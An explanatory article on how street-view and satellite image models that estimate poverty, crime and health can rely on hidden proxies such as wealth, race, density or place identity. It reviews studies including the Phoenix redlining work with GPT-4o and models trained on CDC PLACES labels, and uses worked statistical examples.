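# Hidden socioeconomic proxies in street-view and satellite image models used for public policy

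## How an image becomes a policy estimate, and where a proxy can enter

An image model takes street-view or satellite images of a place and estimates, for example, its poverty rate, air pollution, crime level or residents' health. Governments, aid agencies and researchers use these models where measurements are old, sparse or missing. Images of many of these places already exist, while the usual alternative, a household survey, is expensive. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a yearly Demographic and Health Survey, the standard source on living conditions in poorer countries, costs $1.5 million to $2 million in a single country. It also cites a 2015 World Bank assessment that found censuses and surveys inadequate for monitoring poverty in more than a third of low- and middle-income countries.

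Some of the things a city wants to measure, such as sidewalk width, are visible in images. *UrbanVGGT* (2026), a method for measuring sidewalk width in street-view images, has an average error of 0.25 metres, and anyone can check its estimate for a given street with a tape measure. Income, asthma and burglary rates are not visible, but a model can still estimate them because they tend to be associated with visible features such as large gardens, new cars and broken paving. A proxy is a feature that a model uses in place of the quantity it is supposed to estimate, because the two usually occur together. Tan and colleagues write that satellite poverty mapping is valuable because it captures physical, infrastructural and activity-related proxies for deprivation, since no satellite measures poverty directly. Any estimate of something that isn't visible in an image therefore relies on proxies,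 and the practical questions are which proxies the model uses and whether they remain reliable when an agency applies the estimate.

### From photographs to one number per area

To collect street-view images, a program places points at fixed distances along the streets on a road map and requests photographs for each point from a service such as Google Street View, usually in several directions. *An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling* (2026) used 57,088 points 100 metres apart, with four photographs at each, for a total of 228,352. Satellite studies use images of squares of ground. For *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues collected daytime and night-time images from multiple years, each covering a square 6.72 kilometres on a side around one of roughly 70,000 surveyed neighbourhoods in 38 African countries.

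*From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators* (2026), a suburban study, found no Street View photograph for 1,615 of its 5,651 sampled points (28.6%). The gaps were typically on recently built streets, dead-end residential lanes and footpaths. An area's estimate therefore relies only on the streets the camera car drove. The pattern of gaps suggests that coverage may vary with a district's age or wealth. If it does, the sample is biased before any model runs.

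The next step turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. A convolutional neural network does this by passing small filters over the image in successive layers. Training compares the network's output with the correct answer for each picture and adjusts the network's parameters, over many rounds, to shrink the difference (Zhang, Salazar-Miranda and colleagues, 2023, *Urban Visual Intelligence*). Segmentation assigns every pixel to a category such as road, building or greenery, and researchers use each category's share of the picture. The traffic-safety study had 18 categories. Newer work increasingly replaces convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and weigh each patch against all the others. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (Tang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) traces that shift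 in research on neighbourhoods and health.

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, Howell, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o street-view photographs of Phoenix, Arizona. They first prompted it to describe the housing, façades, infrastructure and vegetation, then to convert that description into a share of households in poverty. The method needs no local training data, so any link it makes between a bare lot and a poverty rate comes from the model's earlier training.

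The other methods need labels, which are the values a model is trained to reproduce for each image or area. For social statistics, researchers usually attach labels by location. Zhang and colleagues describe studies that use each photograph's coordinates to link it to census or other data. All the photographs from one census tract, a US statistical area of a few thousand residents, can then have the same label, whether they show a clinic or a car park. In end-to-end training, nobody specifies which visual cues matter. Training keeps any cue that lowers the model's error, so a model trained to estimate illness can rely on signs of wealth as well as signs of illness.

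A label can itself stand in for the quantity of interest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of widely used tools that rank patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs. Billing records contain costs, and the health systems assume that costs track need. In some health and pollution data, a formula or model calculates the label from income, race, roads or density. A model can predict such a circular label well only by recovering those inputs.

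Proxies can also enter before a model is fitted to any wealth data. The method that made satellite poverty mapping popular, which Jean and colleagues published in 2016, started with a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained it to predict night-time brightness from daytime satellite images. The researchers then fitted the network's features to survey data on wealth. This was reasonable because images were plentiful and surveys were few, but the retraining produced features associated with electric light, and therefore with roads, buildings and density.

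The final step is to average the model's outputs over an area. Howell and colleagues ran each photograph through GPT-4o five times, took the mean, and then averaged 19,480 photographs into figures for 1,145 census block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of single photographs and keeps what a district's photographs have in common. *Learning Street View Representations with Spatiotemporal Contrast* (2025) makes this an explicit aim, on the grounds that predicting socioeconomic indicators depends more on a region's overall ambience than on specific shapes in the scene. Its features predicted health best and crime worst across block groups in Los Angeles. They predicted cancer, mental health and physical health about equally well, which would also be expected from a model that mostly registers how well-off a district is, though this result alone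 cannot show that the model does so.

What reaches the decision-maker is a map or a ranked list, with a figure for its accuracy. Most often the figure is R², the share of the variation between places that the model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. When researchers fit a straight line from a single predictor, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation. The rank correlation, ρ, measures how well the model orders places from low to high, regardless of the size of its errors. It is 1 when the order is perfect and 0 when the predicted order is unrelated to the true one.

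R² is a relative measure, so a model with a high R² can still make large errors. Pettersson and colleagues' model reaches an R² of 0.75 on a wealth index from 0 to 100, near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range they found across eight recent papers. Yet the interval around each estimate must typically be 28.7 points wide to contain the true value 90% of the time. Around the average neighbourhood, an interval that wide spans from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators. When the researchers set a poverty line at 20 points and took each estimate at face value, the model misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it.

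### Four kinds of proxy

Wealth is the most obvious proxy. Houses, cars and gardens cost money, and income is correlated with health, pollution and crime. A model that detects wealth will predict these outcomes correctly where they follow wealth, but it will underestimate pollution in a prosperous suburb downwind of a refinery.

Race can enter a model even when none of its categories refer to people. In their study of redlining, Howell and colleagues excluded categories and inferences about people from both of their methods. Redlining was a US federal agency's practice, in the 1930s, of marking neighbourhoods with larger minority populations as hazardous for lending. Those neighbourhoods were typically older and denser, and decades of disinvestment left them with poorer housing and fewer trees. In a city with that history, tree cover therefore partly reflects where minority residents lived.

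Paved roads, wires, street lights and the spacing of buildings form another group, which reflects infrastructure and density. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 16 million Street View images that found higher rates of obesity and diabetes in US areas with limited infrastructure. Limited infrastructure may itself harm health, but it is also typical of rural and poor places. Satellite models have the same problem on a larger scale, because a model can score well at predicting poverty by separating lit towns from dark countryside, without ranking the villages correctly.

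The last kind is the identity of the place. Architecture, street signs and vegetation differ from city to city, and Zhang and colleagues describe a network that learned to distinguish 18 cities in photographs. A model that recognises a district can return the value that went with that district, or with neighbouring ones, in the training data, without estimating anything about it. Such a model fails when an agency applies it to a city that was not in the training data, whereas a wealth proxy may still work quite well there.

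A single cue, such as the lack of trees in a redlined district, can be several kinds of proxy at once. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they need different remedies. For example, comparing places of equal income exposes a wealth proxy but doesn't show whether a model is recognising specific places.

### A worked example

Suppose a city has an image model that estimates the rate of some disease in each census tract. Income is scored in reverse, with higher numbers for poorer tracts, so that the correlations are positive. This score has a correlation of 0.9 with the model's output and 0.8 with the disease rate. Among tracts of equal income, the output and the disease rate are unrelated.

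These three facts fix the correlation between output and disease. Statisticians express the link between two variables at a fixed value of a third as a partial correlation, which is zero exactly when

r(output, disease) − r(output, income) × r(income, disease) = 0

so r(output, disease) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and R² = 0.72² ≈ 0.52.

The model predicts disease only through income, but a city could easily take its R² of 0.52, just under the range in the satellite poverty literature, as evidence that it detects disease. Income alone would give an R² of 0.8² = 0.64, so a table of tract incomes would predict disease better than the images do, and adding the images to the table would not improve the prediction. The other 36% of the variation in disease is between tracts with the same income, where the model's output carries no information about disease.

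The same comparison is possible with real data, using a non-image baseline, which is a prediction made without the image. In Phoenix, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimates explained 60% of the variation in official poverty rates, census demographics explained 56%, and both together explained 69%. By subtraction, 47 of the 60 points overlap with demographics and 13 do not. The images therefore added information in Phoenix, unlike in the invented city. It is less clear whether that information was visible disrepair, or the age of the housing or the recognisable look of particular districts.

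A high R² does not show that the thing being estimated is visible in the image. In the same study, GPT-4o explained 60% of the variation in poverty but only 40% of the variation in tree canopy, even though canopy is visible and poverty is not. Part of the reason may be that street cameras miss trees behind houses, though this is an inference from the study's design.

### Three uses of the same output

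The invented model does fairly well for a health department that wants to describe where the disease is. If the values follow bell curves, the tenth of tracts with the highest output has an average disease rate about 1.26 standard deviations above the city average (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a tract from that average). A doctor looking for the worst-affected side of town would find it, and the proxy would do no harm. But a researcher who used the map in place of disease data to study inequality would overstate how closely illness follows poverty, because the map correlates 0.9 with income while the disease itself correlates 0.8.

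The model's errors matter more when its estimates are used to allocate money. Suppose the model uses income as a proxy for disease, and two tracts both have average income, but one has a disease rate well above the city's average and the other well below. The model's expected estimate is the same for both, so which one ranks higher is a matter of chance. Across the city, tracts that are sicker than their income would suggest, perhaps because of an old factory or an ageing population, lose money to tracts that are poor but fairly healthy. If the proxy were race instead of income, equally sick tracts would receive different sums depending on the race of their residents.

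A fund must also choose a rule for whom to help, and better accuracy cannot settle that choice. Liu and colleagues contrast sending help where the expected outcome without it is worst, E[Y(0) | X], with sending it where it is expected to improve the outcome most, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without help, and X is what the agency knows about the recipient. An image model trained to predict poverty serves only the first rule. Liu and colleagues see good reasons for that rule, since putting the neediest first matches common ideas of fairness, but ask that agencies make the choice openly. The two rules can select quite different recipients. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya and concluded that targeting on deprivation alone was unattractive there by standard welfare criteria,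 unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive.

The proxy does the most damage when a city uses the model to decide what to change. Suppose the hypothetical model works by detecting tree cover and well-kept façades, both signs of income. If the city plants trees, paints walls and photographs the streets again, the estimated disease rate falls, even though in this example the actual rate does not. Conversely, a new clinic could halve the actual rate without changing the façades, and the estimate would not fall.

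Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, examines studies that use predictions as outcomes. A model may capture the stable differences between people or places, their natural changes over time, and the change that a programme causes, each to a different degree. If the programme's true effect is γ and the model's predictions reflect a fraction η of it, the study will estimate η × γ. A model that predicts consumption from whether someone lives in a wealthier area has an η of zero, because a cash grant does not change where the person lives. Such a model can still be very accurate. With the values in Reich's simulations (a spread of 1,400 between people, 600 within a person over time, and a true effect of 200), a model that captured only the stable differences would reach an R² of about 0.84, by Reich's formula, but a study using it would estimate an effect of zero. Reich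 proposes measuring the same units twice to see whether the predictions change when the outcomes do, which is a partial check that requires no experiment.

The cues a model uses to predict poverty may not be useful targets for policy. *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies* (2022) discusses a satellite poverty model that uses night-light intensity, roofing material and distance to urban areas, and suggests that interpreting the model may help show which factors to support or suppress. A metal roof is a good sign that a household has money. Handing out metal roofs would immediately raise the model's estimate of a household's wealth, but the model gives no basis for judging how much the roofs would improve the household's actual position.

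The Phoenix study used image estimates to measure the effect of redlining. Redlined areas came out 0.58 standard deviations poorer by GPT-4o's estimates and 0.64 by official data, a gap that was not statistically significant, and the study calls such models "policy-grade instruments". But redlining left lasting differences between places, the kind of variation a proxy captures well. Judging from the study's design, the result gives little reason to expect the same estimates to detect what a programme changed last year.

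### When a stable correlation is enough

Economists have a well-known defence of prediction without causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people with an interest in rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, for which it matters whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella, for which a forecast will do. Formally, let π be the payoff, X₀ the decision and Y the outcome:

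dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term depends on the level of Y, which can be predicted, while the second contains the effect of the decision on Y, which requires causal knowledge to estimate. Carrying an umbrella does not affect rain, so in that case the second term is zero and only the accuracy of the prediction matters. The study's medical example is hip and knee replacement, which is futile for a patient who dies within months. The study predicted deaths from 3,305 variables in insurance claims without testing whether any of them was a cause. In its simulation, reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to lower-risk patients averted 10,512 futile procedures and redirected $158 million a year.

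Finding unmet need where nobody has run a survey is largely a prediction problem. An agency deciding where to send a mobile clinic or a survey team does not need to know why a village is poor, so it can use a roof or an unlit road as a proxy as long as that feature stays correlated with poverty. A fair evaluation also compares the model with what officials would do without it. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations without a model generally fall back on manual rules and priority categories, which have biases of their own.

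Pettersson and colleagues show that an imperfect proxy can be useful for allocating aid if an agency accounts for its errors. Under their procedure, the agency withholds aid from neighbourhoods predicted with high confidence to be above the poverty line, pays those predicted with high confidence to be below it, and surveys the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, using a model trained only on other countries, this delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood on average than paying or surveying every neighbourhood.

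The procedure's guarantee depends on the correlation staying the same. The surveyed places used to set the error margins must resemble the places where the agency acts, and the researchers advise a small, recent survey in each region, repeated as conditions change. The guarantee also holds only on average across all neighbourhoods, so it may fail for a particular group. In the invented city, most of the tracts with more illness than their incomes suggest could go without help while the overall error rate stays within its limit.

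## What street and satellite images reveal about income and race

An image model can use a proxy for a neighbourhood's income or racial make-up only if the proxy is visible from the street or from above. Rich and poor parts of a city can differ in tree cover, housing quality, cycle lanes and types of shop, as *Do poverty and wealth look the same the world over?* notes before comparing street images from 12 cities. Since at least 2017, researchers have been measuring how well such differences predict official statistics. The images have predicted income quite well in most of the places researchers have tried.

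### A census of cars

In *Using deep learning and Google Street View to estimate the demographic makeup*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) looked only at cars. They collected about 50 million Street View images of 200 US cities, most of them from 2013. A detector that recognises objects by their parts and how those parts are arranged found 22 million vehicles. A convolutional network then sorted the vehicles into 2,657 categories by make, model, body type and year. It chose the exact category only 33% of the time, but it got the make right for 66% of cars and distinguished US from foreign cars 88% of the time. Many of the errors are harmless because confusing two versions of the same Honda hardly changes a neighbourhood's profile.

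The researchers summarised the cars in each city, zip code or voting precinct in 88 numbers, such as the average price, the fuel economy and the share of each make. They fitted simple linear and logistic models to counties whose names begin with A, B or C and tested them on the remaining counties, so the estimates used no census or voting data from the test areas. Across 165 test cities, the estimates' correlation with official figures was 0.82 for median household income, 0.87 for the Asian share of residents, 0.81 for the Black share and 0.77 for the white share. The correlations for education ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, and the correlation for the 2008 presidential vote was 0.73. A city with more sedans than pickup trucks had an 88% chance of having voted Democratic.

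The correlations were often weaker for smaller areas, at 0.57 for precinct votes and 0.58 for the Black share of the population across Seattle's zip codes. The method failed completely for the share of farmers, where the correlation was 0.0.

This model uses only data about cars, yet it estimated race about as well as income. Hondas and Toyotas indicated Asian neighbourhoods, while Buicks and Oldsmobiles indicated Black ones. A companion paper, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017), found that the best single predictor of a zip code's income was the share of foreign-made cars, with a correlation of 0.47, just ahead of the average car price at 0.44. All 88 car measures together reached 0.70. The same measures predicted cities' burglary rates with a correlation of 0.61. A burglary model built on them could be using them as proxies for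 income, race, both or neither, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which.

More recent work has found similar information in satellite images. *Demographics-Informed Neural Network for Multi-Modal Spatiotemporal forecasting of Urban Growth* (2025) reports an R² of 0.84 for white population and 0.73 for Black population, and connects the difference to the history of segregation. *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery* (2026) combines street and satellite images to estimate how much people from different income groups cross paths in a community during the day. Its estimates correlated at 0.77 with the reference values across 10,030 communities.

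### Twelve outcomes from the same London photographs

Comparing outcomes is easier when one method predicts all of them from the same images. Suel, Polak and colleagues (2019) did this for London in *Measuring social, environmental and health inequalities using deep learning and street imagery*, using four photographs at each of 156,581 postcodes. They started with a network already trained on everyday photographs and, for each of 12 outcomes, trained new final layers to place each postcode in one of ten ranked groups (deciles). The labels came from official statistics for 4,838 small areas with about 1,600 residents each.

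The average correlation between true and predicted deciles was 0.77. The correlation was highest, at 0.86, for mean income and for an index of the living environment that combines housing quality, air pollution and road safety. It was 0.82 for overcrowding and lowest, at 0.57, for crime, which the researchers measured from police records. The network placed 72% of areas within one decile of the correct one for income, but only 47% for crime.

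Accuracy for "health" depended considerably on which label the researchers chose. It reached 0.79 for an index based on hospital admissions, illness and death rates, but 0.66 for residents' own reports of bad health. One possible reason, which Suel and colleagues point out, is that people's expectations of health vary with their social position, which affects what they report.

Judging by the study's design, these figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers withheld a fifth of the postcodes at a time, but each small area has about 32 postcodes that share a label. If the split was random within areas, the network had already been trained on most of the other postcodes in a typical test area and could partly have recognised the area. A network trained only on London still reached average correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in three other English urban areas, so recognising particular London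 streets cannot explain most of its accuracy.

### How much the method matters

In *Urban visual intelligence: Uncovering hidden city profiles*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) segmented 27 million Street View images from seven US metropolitan areas and calculated the share of pixels showing features that a person can name, such as trees, sky, façades and vehicles. They then used a linear regression that drops weak predictors to estimate 18 statistics for each area. The best R² across cities and area sizes was 0.87 for the share of commuters who drive alone, 0.68 for physical inactivity, 0.64 for violent crime and 0.62 for the share of people below twice the poverty line. The lowest was 0.48, for cancer. For poverty, Howell and colleagues, in the Phoenix study, cite a range of 0.10 to 0.50 across the cities that Fan, Zhang and colleagues studied.

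Fan and colleagues also compared the images with a non-image baseline of population, age, the share of non-white residents and distance from downtown. Adding the image features raised R² by 5 to 25 percentage points. The images therefore contain information beyond race and age, but the baseline did not include income, so much of the gain could reflect wealth. The baseline alone predicted cancer and diabetes better than the images did.

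*CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, reported much lower figures for some of the same outcomes. The researchers had 17 vision-language models score photographs on 13 visual attributes adapted from Fan and colleagues' list, then fitted a similar regression to the scores. The best of these models reached an R² of 0.59 for building height, 0.25 for mental health and 0.11 for violent crime. A specialised image model reached 0.81, 0.40 and 0.15.

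| Study | Income or poverty | Crime | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues (companion paper) | 0.49 (zip codes) | 0.37 (burglary, cities) | – |
| Suel and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.44 self-reported, 0.62 index |
| Fan and colleagues, best results | 0.62 | 0.64 (violent) | 0.48 cancer to 0.68 inactivity |
| *CityLens*, best model | – | 0.15 (violent) | 0.40 (mental health) |

The table gives R², which for the first two rows is the square of the published correlation. The studies differ in their areas, labels and numbers of photographs. *CityLens* used ten street photographs per place, while Fan and colleagues averaged more than 700 even for their smallest units. A low score therefore means that one method extracted little information from the images, which may contain more.

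### Redlining in Phoenix

In a 2025 study of redlining in Phoenix, Howell and colleagues wrote the proxies into the prompts, which makes them unusually explicit. For each photograph, GPT-4o chose a housing type from a fixed list, recorded signs of poor upkeep on the façade, and checked the surroundings for 14 signs of deprivation, including dirt lots, debris, very old vehicles, cracked sidewalks and window bars. It then estimated poverty from these findings, first as one of five bands and then as a number within the band. Because the estimate depends on visible conditions, a poor household on a well-kept street is hard to detect.

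The researchers then compared redlined areas with two other groups, using official data, GPT-4o's estimates and a conventional segmentation model separately. Only 27 of the 1,145 block groups were redlined. The first comparison group was meant to represent areas with the top historical grade, but Phoenix has only one such block group, so the researchers added 149 affluent ones from Gilbert, a nearby suburb. The second group combined 49 block groups with middle grades and 919 ungraded ones. Because the first comparison is mostly between old city neighbourhoods and a prosperous suburb, differences in wealth should be especially easy to see.

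In the main test, GPT-4o's estimate of the poverty gap was close to the official 0.64 standard deviations, while the segmentation estimate was only 0.23. Howell and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o captures disrepair and neglect that pixel counts miss. Segmentation also explained just 29% of the variation in poverty, about half as much as GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's estimates agree less fully with official data than the study's summary suggests. In separate regressions that account for spillovers between neighbouring areas, the poverty gap with the affluent group was 0.35 in official data and 0.68 in GPT-4o's estimates. Part of this difference may come from how each regression divides the effect between an area and its neighbours. For tree canopy, the study's text reports no significant difference between GPT-4o and official data, but a supplementary table shows one. When the canopy regression includes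 spillovers, official data show a deficit of 0.33 and GPT-4o's estimates show none.

GPT-4o's poverty estimates were also far too low. They averaged 20% in redlined areas, where the official average was 62%, and were about a third of the official figures in the other two groups as well. The researchers standardised all outcomes before comparing the gaps, which removes this error. An agency could use the estimates to rank neighbourhoods, but would need to recalibrate the estimates before using them to count poor households.

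The researchers did not ask GPT-4o about race. But when they predicted official poverty from demographics, adding GPT-4o's estimate reduced the coefficient on the Hispanic share of residents from 0.31 to 0.15. The estimate and the Hispanic share therefore contain some of the same information. This could be because GPT-4o associates certain streets with Hispanic residents, or because the city's poorer, more Hispanic areas have more visible disrepair. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations.

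### Information that is present and information that is used

A neural network's final layer weighs the features from the earlier layers to produce a prediction. Researchers can freeze the earlier layers and train a new final layer to predict income or race. If the new layer predicts either one well, the features contain information about it, but the original final layer may still give that information no weight.

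Researchers have examined whether models use the racial information they encode most closely in medical imaging. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) responded to an earlier finding that a patient's race could be predicted from the features of networks trained to detect disease. They distinguish three cases. In the first, the disease and race predictions use separate features. In the second, they use the same features with different weights. In the third, the two tasks are so closely related that solving one largely solves the other. A new final layer can predict race in the second and third cases, but in the second the disease prediction does not depend on race.

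A small invented example with neighbourhoods shows how this is possible. Suppose a network's features are building density, a, and building age, b, which are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Its illness estimate is a + b, because illness is more common in dense, old districts. Income happens to follow a − b, because dense, new districts are rich. Then

Cov(a + b, a − b) = Var(a) − Var(b) = 0

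An auditor could calculate income exactly from the two features, although the illness estimate is uncorrelated with income.

Income and illness are usually correlated in real cities, so even a perfect illness detector would produce estimates correlated with income. Such a correlation therefore does not prove that a model uses income, and neither does the presence of income information in its features.

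An image model can contain information that it did not learn for its task. For example, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports that models trained to estimate breast density could be adapted to predict race with 73% to 76% accuracy. Accuracy was about the same whether or not the original training had included patients of different races. A model trained without racial variation could not have learned race as a shortcut, so the information was probably a by-product of describing the image.

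Information about income or race in a model's features may be harmful. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, race and sex in the features of disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, and linked this to unequal performance across groups. Finding income or race in a model's features is a good reason to investigate further, since a model can use only information that its features contain.

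To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change something and see whether the prediction changes. One option is to remove the information from the model's features. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one such method, which Elazar and colleagues developed for language models in 2021. They erased a property from a model's features, measured how the model's behaviour changed, and compared this with the effect of erasing the same number of directions at random. Without that comparison, any damage to the model could look like evidence that it used the property. They found that how easily a property could be read from the features did not correlate with how much it mattered to the task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reached a similar result for language. The information was readable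 at nearly every location examined, but it affected the output at only a few of them.

Another option is to change the image. Replacing only the old cars in a photograph with new ones would test whether a health model uses the cars. Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, replaced whole photographs with those of other places while keeping the accompanying text. This test shows how much a prediction depends on the image, but not which part matters. Comparing places of equal income, as in the invented city above, needs no access to the model, but it does not identify the visual cue behind the estimates either.

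### One wealth signal or several

When a model predicts income, education, employment and health about equally well, an obvious suspicion is that it detects wealth and reports it under different names. The London results make it possible to check this roughly. Income deprivation and employment deprivation have a correlation of 0.95 there, and the network's correlation with income deprivation is 0.81. If the employment network had merely reproduced the income estimates, and their errors were unrelated to employment, it would have reached

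0.81 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

which is exactly the accuracy that Suel and colleagues report for employment deprivation. A wealth signal is enough to explain that result, though the match does not prove that the network relied on one.

The living environment has an average correlation of only 0.28 with the other outcomes, so even a perfect detector of income would probably predict it poorly, yet the network reached 0.86. The network must therefore have picked up something besides wealth. In London, the living environment is worse in the inner city, even in wealthy areas, and improves towards the outskirts, so a network could predict much of the index from building density or distance from the centre without detecting damp housing or dirty air. Fan and colleagues' US results also suggest at least two signals, because population data alone explained up to 83% of the variation in miles driven but almost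 none of the variation in health.

Similar accuracies have other possible causes. Poverty may contribute to the other outcomes, or the official labels may share inputs. Many statistics also change gradually across a city, so a model that recognises the district can predict all of them reasonably well. In Tan's tests, for example, the median of five nearby areas predicted population better than any of the three vision-language models using images alone. Different accuracies don't rule out a single wealth signal either, because such a signal would predict each outcome only as well as wealth does.

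A more informative check is to compare the predicted maps with one another. Suppose the true correlation between crime and income is 0.4, but the correlation between a model's estimates of them is 0.9. That gap would be strong evidence that both estimates rely on a common proxy, such as wealth, density or location. An agency could run this check before using either map, because it requires only the predictions and the official figures.

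## Health estimates trained on labels built from demographic data

Image models of neighbourhood health in the United States often use labels from PLACES, a dataset of disease rates for nearly every census tract. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes the dataset and calculates each tract's rates from the make-up of its population, because surveying every tract would be very expensive. These small-area estimates make circular labels because their main inputs include age, race, education and poverty.

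### How CDC calculates a tract's disease rate

CDC starts with a national telephone survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, in which adults report their own weight, diagnoses and habits. For each health measure it fits a multilevel logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a person has a condition from the person's characteristics and location. Greenlund, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *PLACES*, list the inputs: 13 age groups, two sexes, eight racial or ethnic categories, four levels of education, and the share of adults in the county below 150% of the federal poverty level. Each state and county also has its own term, for differences that the other inputs leave unexplained. In simplified form, if p is the probability that an adult has obesity,

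log(p / (1 − p)) = age + sex + race or ethnicity + education + poverty + state term + county term

CDC then applies this model to the whole population. Age, sex and race or ethnicity combine into 13 × 2 × 8 = 208 categories, and the census counts the people in each category for every block, the smallest census area. Those counts have no breakdown by education, so a resampling procedure assigns education levels. According to CDC's *PLACES Data FAQs*, the tract's own poverty rate enters at this stage, although the model was fitted with county poverty. The estimate for a tract is the expected number of cases divided by the number of adults:

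tract estimate = Σ (N_g × p_g) / Σ N_g

N_g is the number of adults in category g, and p_g is their predicted probability. CDC repeats the calculation for 1,000 random draws of the model's parameters and publishes the average with a 95% interval. CDC reports that the 2025 release contains 40 measures produced this way, including arthritis and lack of exercise.

A simplified example has only two categories of resident, with predicted obesity rates of 25% and 40%. A tract where the first category makes up 80% of adults has an estimate of 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 28%. A tract in the same county where it makes up 30% has an estimate of 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 40 = 35.5%. CDC could calculate both figures without interviewing anyone in either tract.

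The model has no term for individual tracts because the survey records identify a respondent's county but no smaller area. Two tracts in one county with the same population profile and poverty rate therefore have practically the same estimate, even if one has much better clinics or a contaminated water supply. CDC acknowledges in its FAQs that an estimate depends "mainly upon the demographic characteristics of that local area".

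CDC's advice to users follows from the method. In *Using the Data*, it warns researchers who adjust for an area's demographics in a regression on PLACES estimates that "caution should be taken when interpreting results". The estimates also "should not be used to evaluate the effect of local public health programs", because the model does not include those effects. If a campaign reduced smoking in one neighbourhood, the estimate would stay close to what its population profile predicts. CDC suggests using PLACES as a baseline and running a local survey to measure the change. It also advises against using the estimates to track local trends or to rank the overall health of areas.

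The estimates still contain information about health because they draw on survey data about how illness varies with age, education and the other inputs. CDC's validation studies found moderate to strong correlations with direct survey results for states, counties and cities. For smaller areas, Greenlund and colleagues report that there is too little comparable local data for extensive validation. Validation is therefore most limited for tracts, the level most image studies use.

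CDC's nutrition and physical activity division also used 2015 county obesity estimates from the PLACES approach to decide eligibility for funding under its High Obesity Program. County estimates have a firmer basis than tract estimates because the model's county term reflects survey answers from the county's own residents.

### What training on these labels rewards

Let L be a tract's label, D its demographic profile and poverty rate, and C its county and state. Apart from small random variation in the calculation, L = f(D, C). A model trained to minimise squared error approaches the average label of all the places that look alike:

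best prediction = E[L | image] = E[f(D, C) | image]

An image can therefore improve the prediction only by providing information about the population or the location. The true disease rate is L + δ, where L is the label and δ is the amount by which a tract is sicker or healthier than its population profile and county would suggest. A health department would hope to learn δ from photographs, but the label does not include it.

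If new sports facilities reduced obesity in the second tract above from 35.5% to 30%, the label would still be 35.5%. A model that predicted 30% based on the facilities would have an error of 5.5 points, and further training would push its prediction back up. If such facilities are more common in wealthy tracts, the model may learn to associate them with low obesity, but only because they indicate wealth.

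Common safeguards do not detect this problem. Spatially blocked validation, which tests a model on cities kept out of training, can detect a model that has memorised places. But the CDC uses the same method nationwide, so a model that estimates race and poverty well will also pass in a new city. Removing racial and economic information from the model's features would reduce its measured accuracy, because the labels were built with that information.

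A baseline that uses only census data is more informative, but a gain over it is hard to interpret. If the baseline includes only a few census variables, images might improve on it just by recovering demographic details that those variables omit.

### Obesity estimates from 2018 to 2025

In *Use of Deep Learning to Examine the Association of the Built Environment*, Maharana and Nsoesie (2018) analysed nearly 150,000 satellite images of 1,695 tracts in Los Angeles, Memphis, San Antonio and the Seattle area. Their labels came from the 500 Cities project, the forerunner of PLACES. A network already trained to recognise everyday objects converted each image into 4,096 features. The researchers averaged these by tract and fitted a regression that discards features with little predictive value.

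The image features explained 64.8% of the variation in obesity in data not used for fitting. Within individual regions, the figure ranged from 55.8% in Seattle to 73.3% in Memphis. Data on the locations of shops, restaurants, gyms and other places explained 42.4% of the variation across all tracts.

To check whether the images were revealing income, Maharana and Nsoesie used the same features to predict it. The features explained 62.1% of the variation in income per person in Los Angeles, 58.2% in San Antonio, 37.6% in Seattle and 23.2% in Memphis. They concluded that socioeconomic status could account for most of the association between the features and obesity in Los Angeles and San Antonio. They took the lower figures in Seattle and Memphis as a sign that the features also captured something else.

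In Memphis, the images predicted obesity very well but income poorly, which suggests that the obesity predictions relied on something other than income. That could be parks and street layout, as the researchers propose. But the formula behind the obesity labels also includes race, age and education, and the study did not test how well the images predicted any of these or include a demographics-only baseline. Its results therefore can't show whether the predictions relied on the built environment or on these other inputs.

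The circular labels also affect how to interpret the model's errors. The model overestimated obesity in some high-income tracts in eastern Memphis. Maharana and Nsoesie suggest that residents there can afford gyms even where the streets discourage walking, but the labels used no data on gym use in those tracts. The low obesity rates in the labels probably reflect the survey answers of demographically similar people elsewhere.

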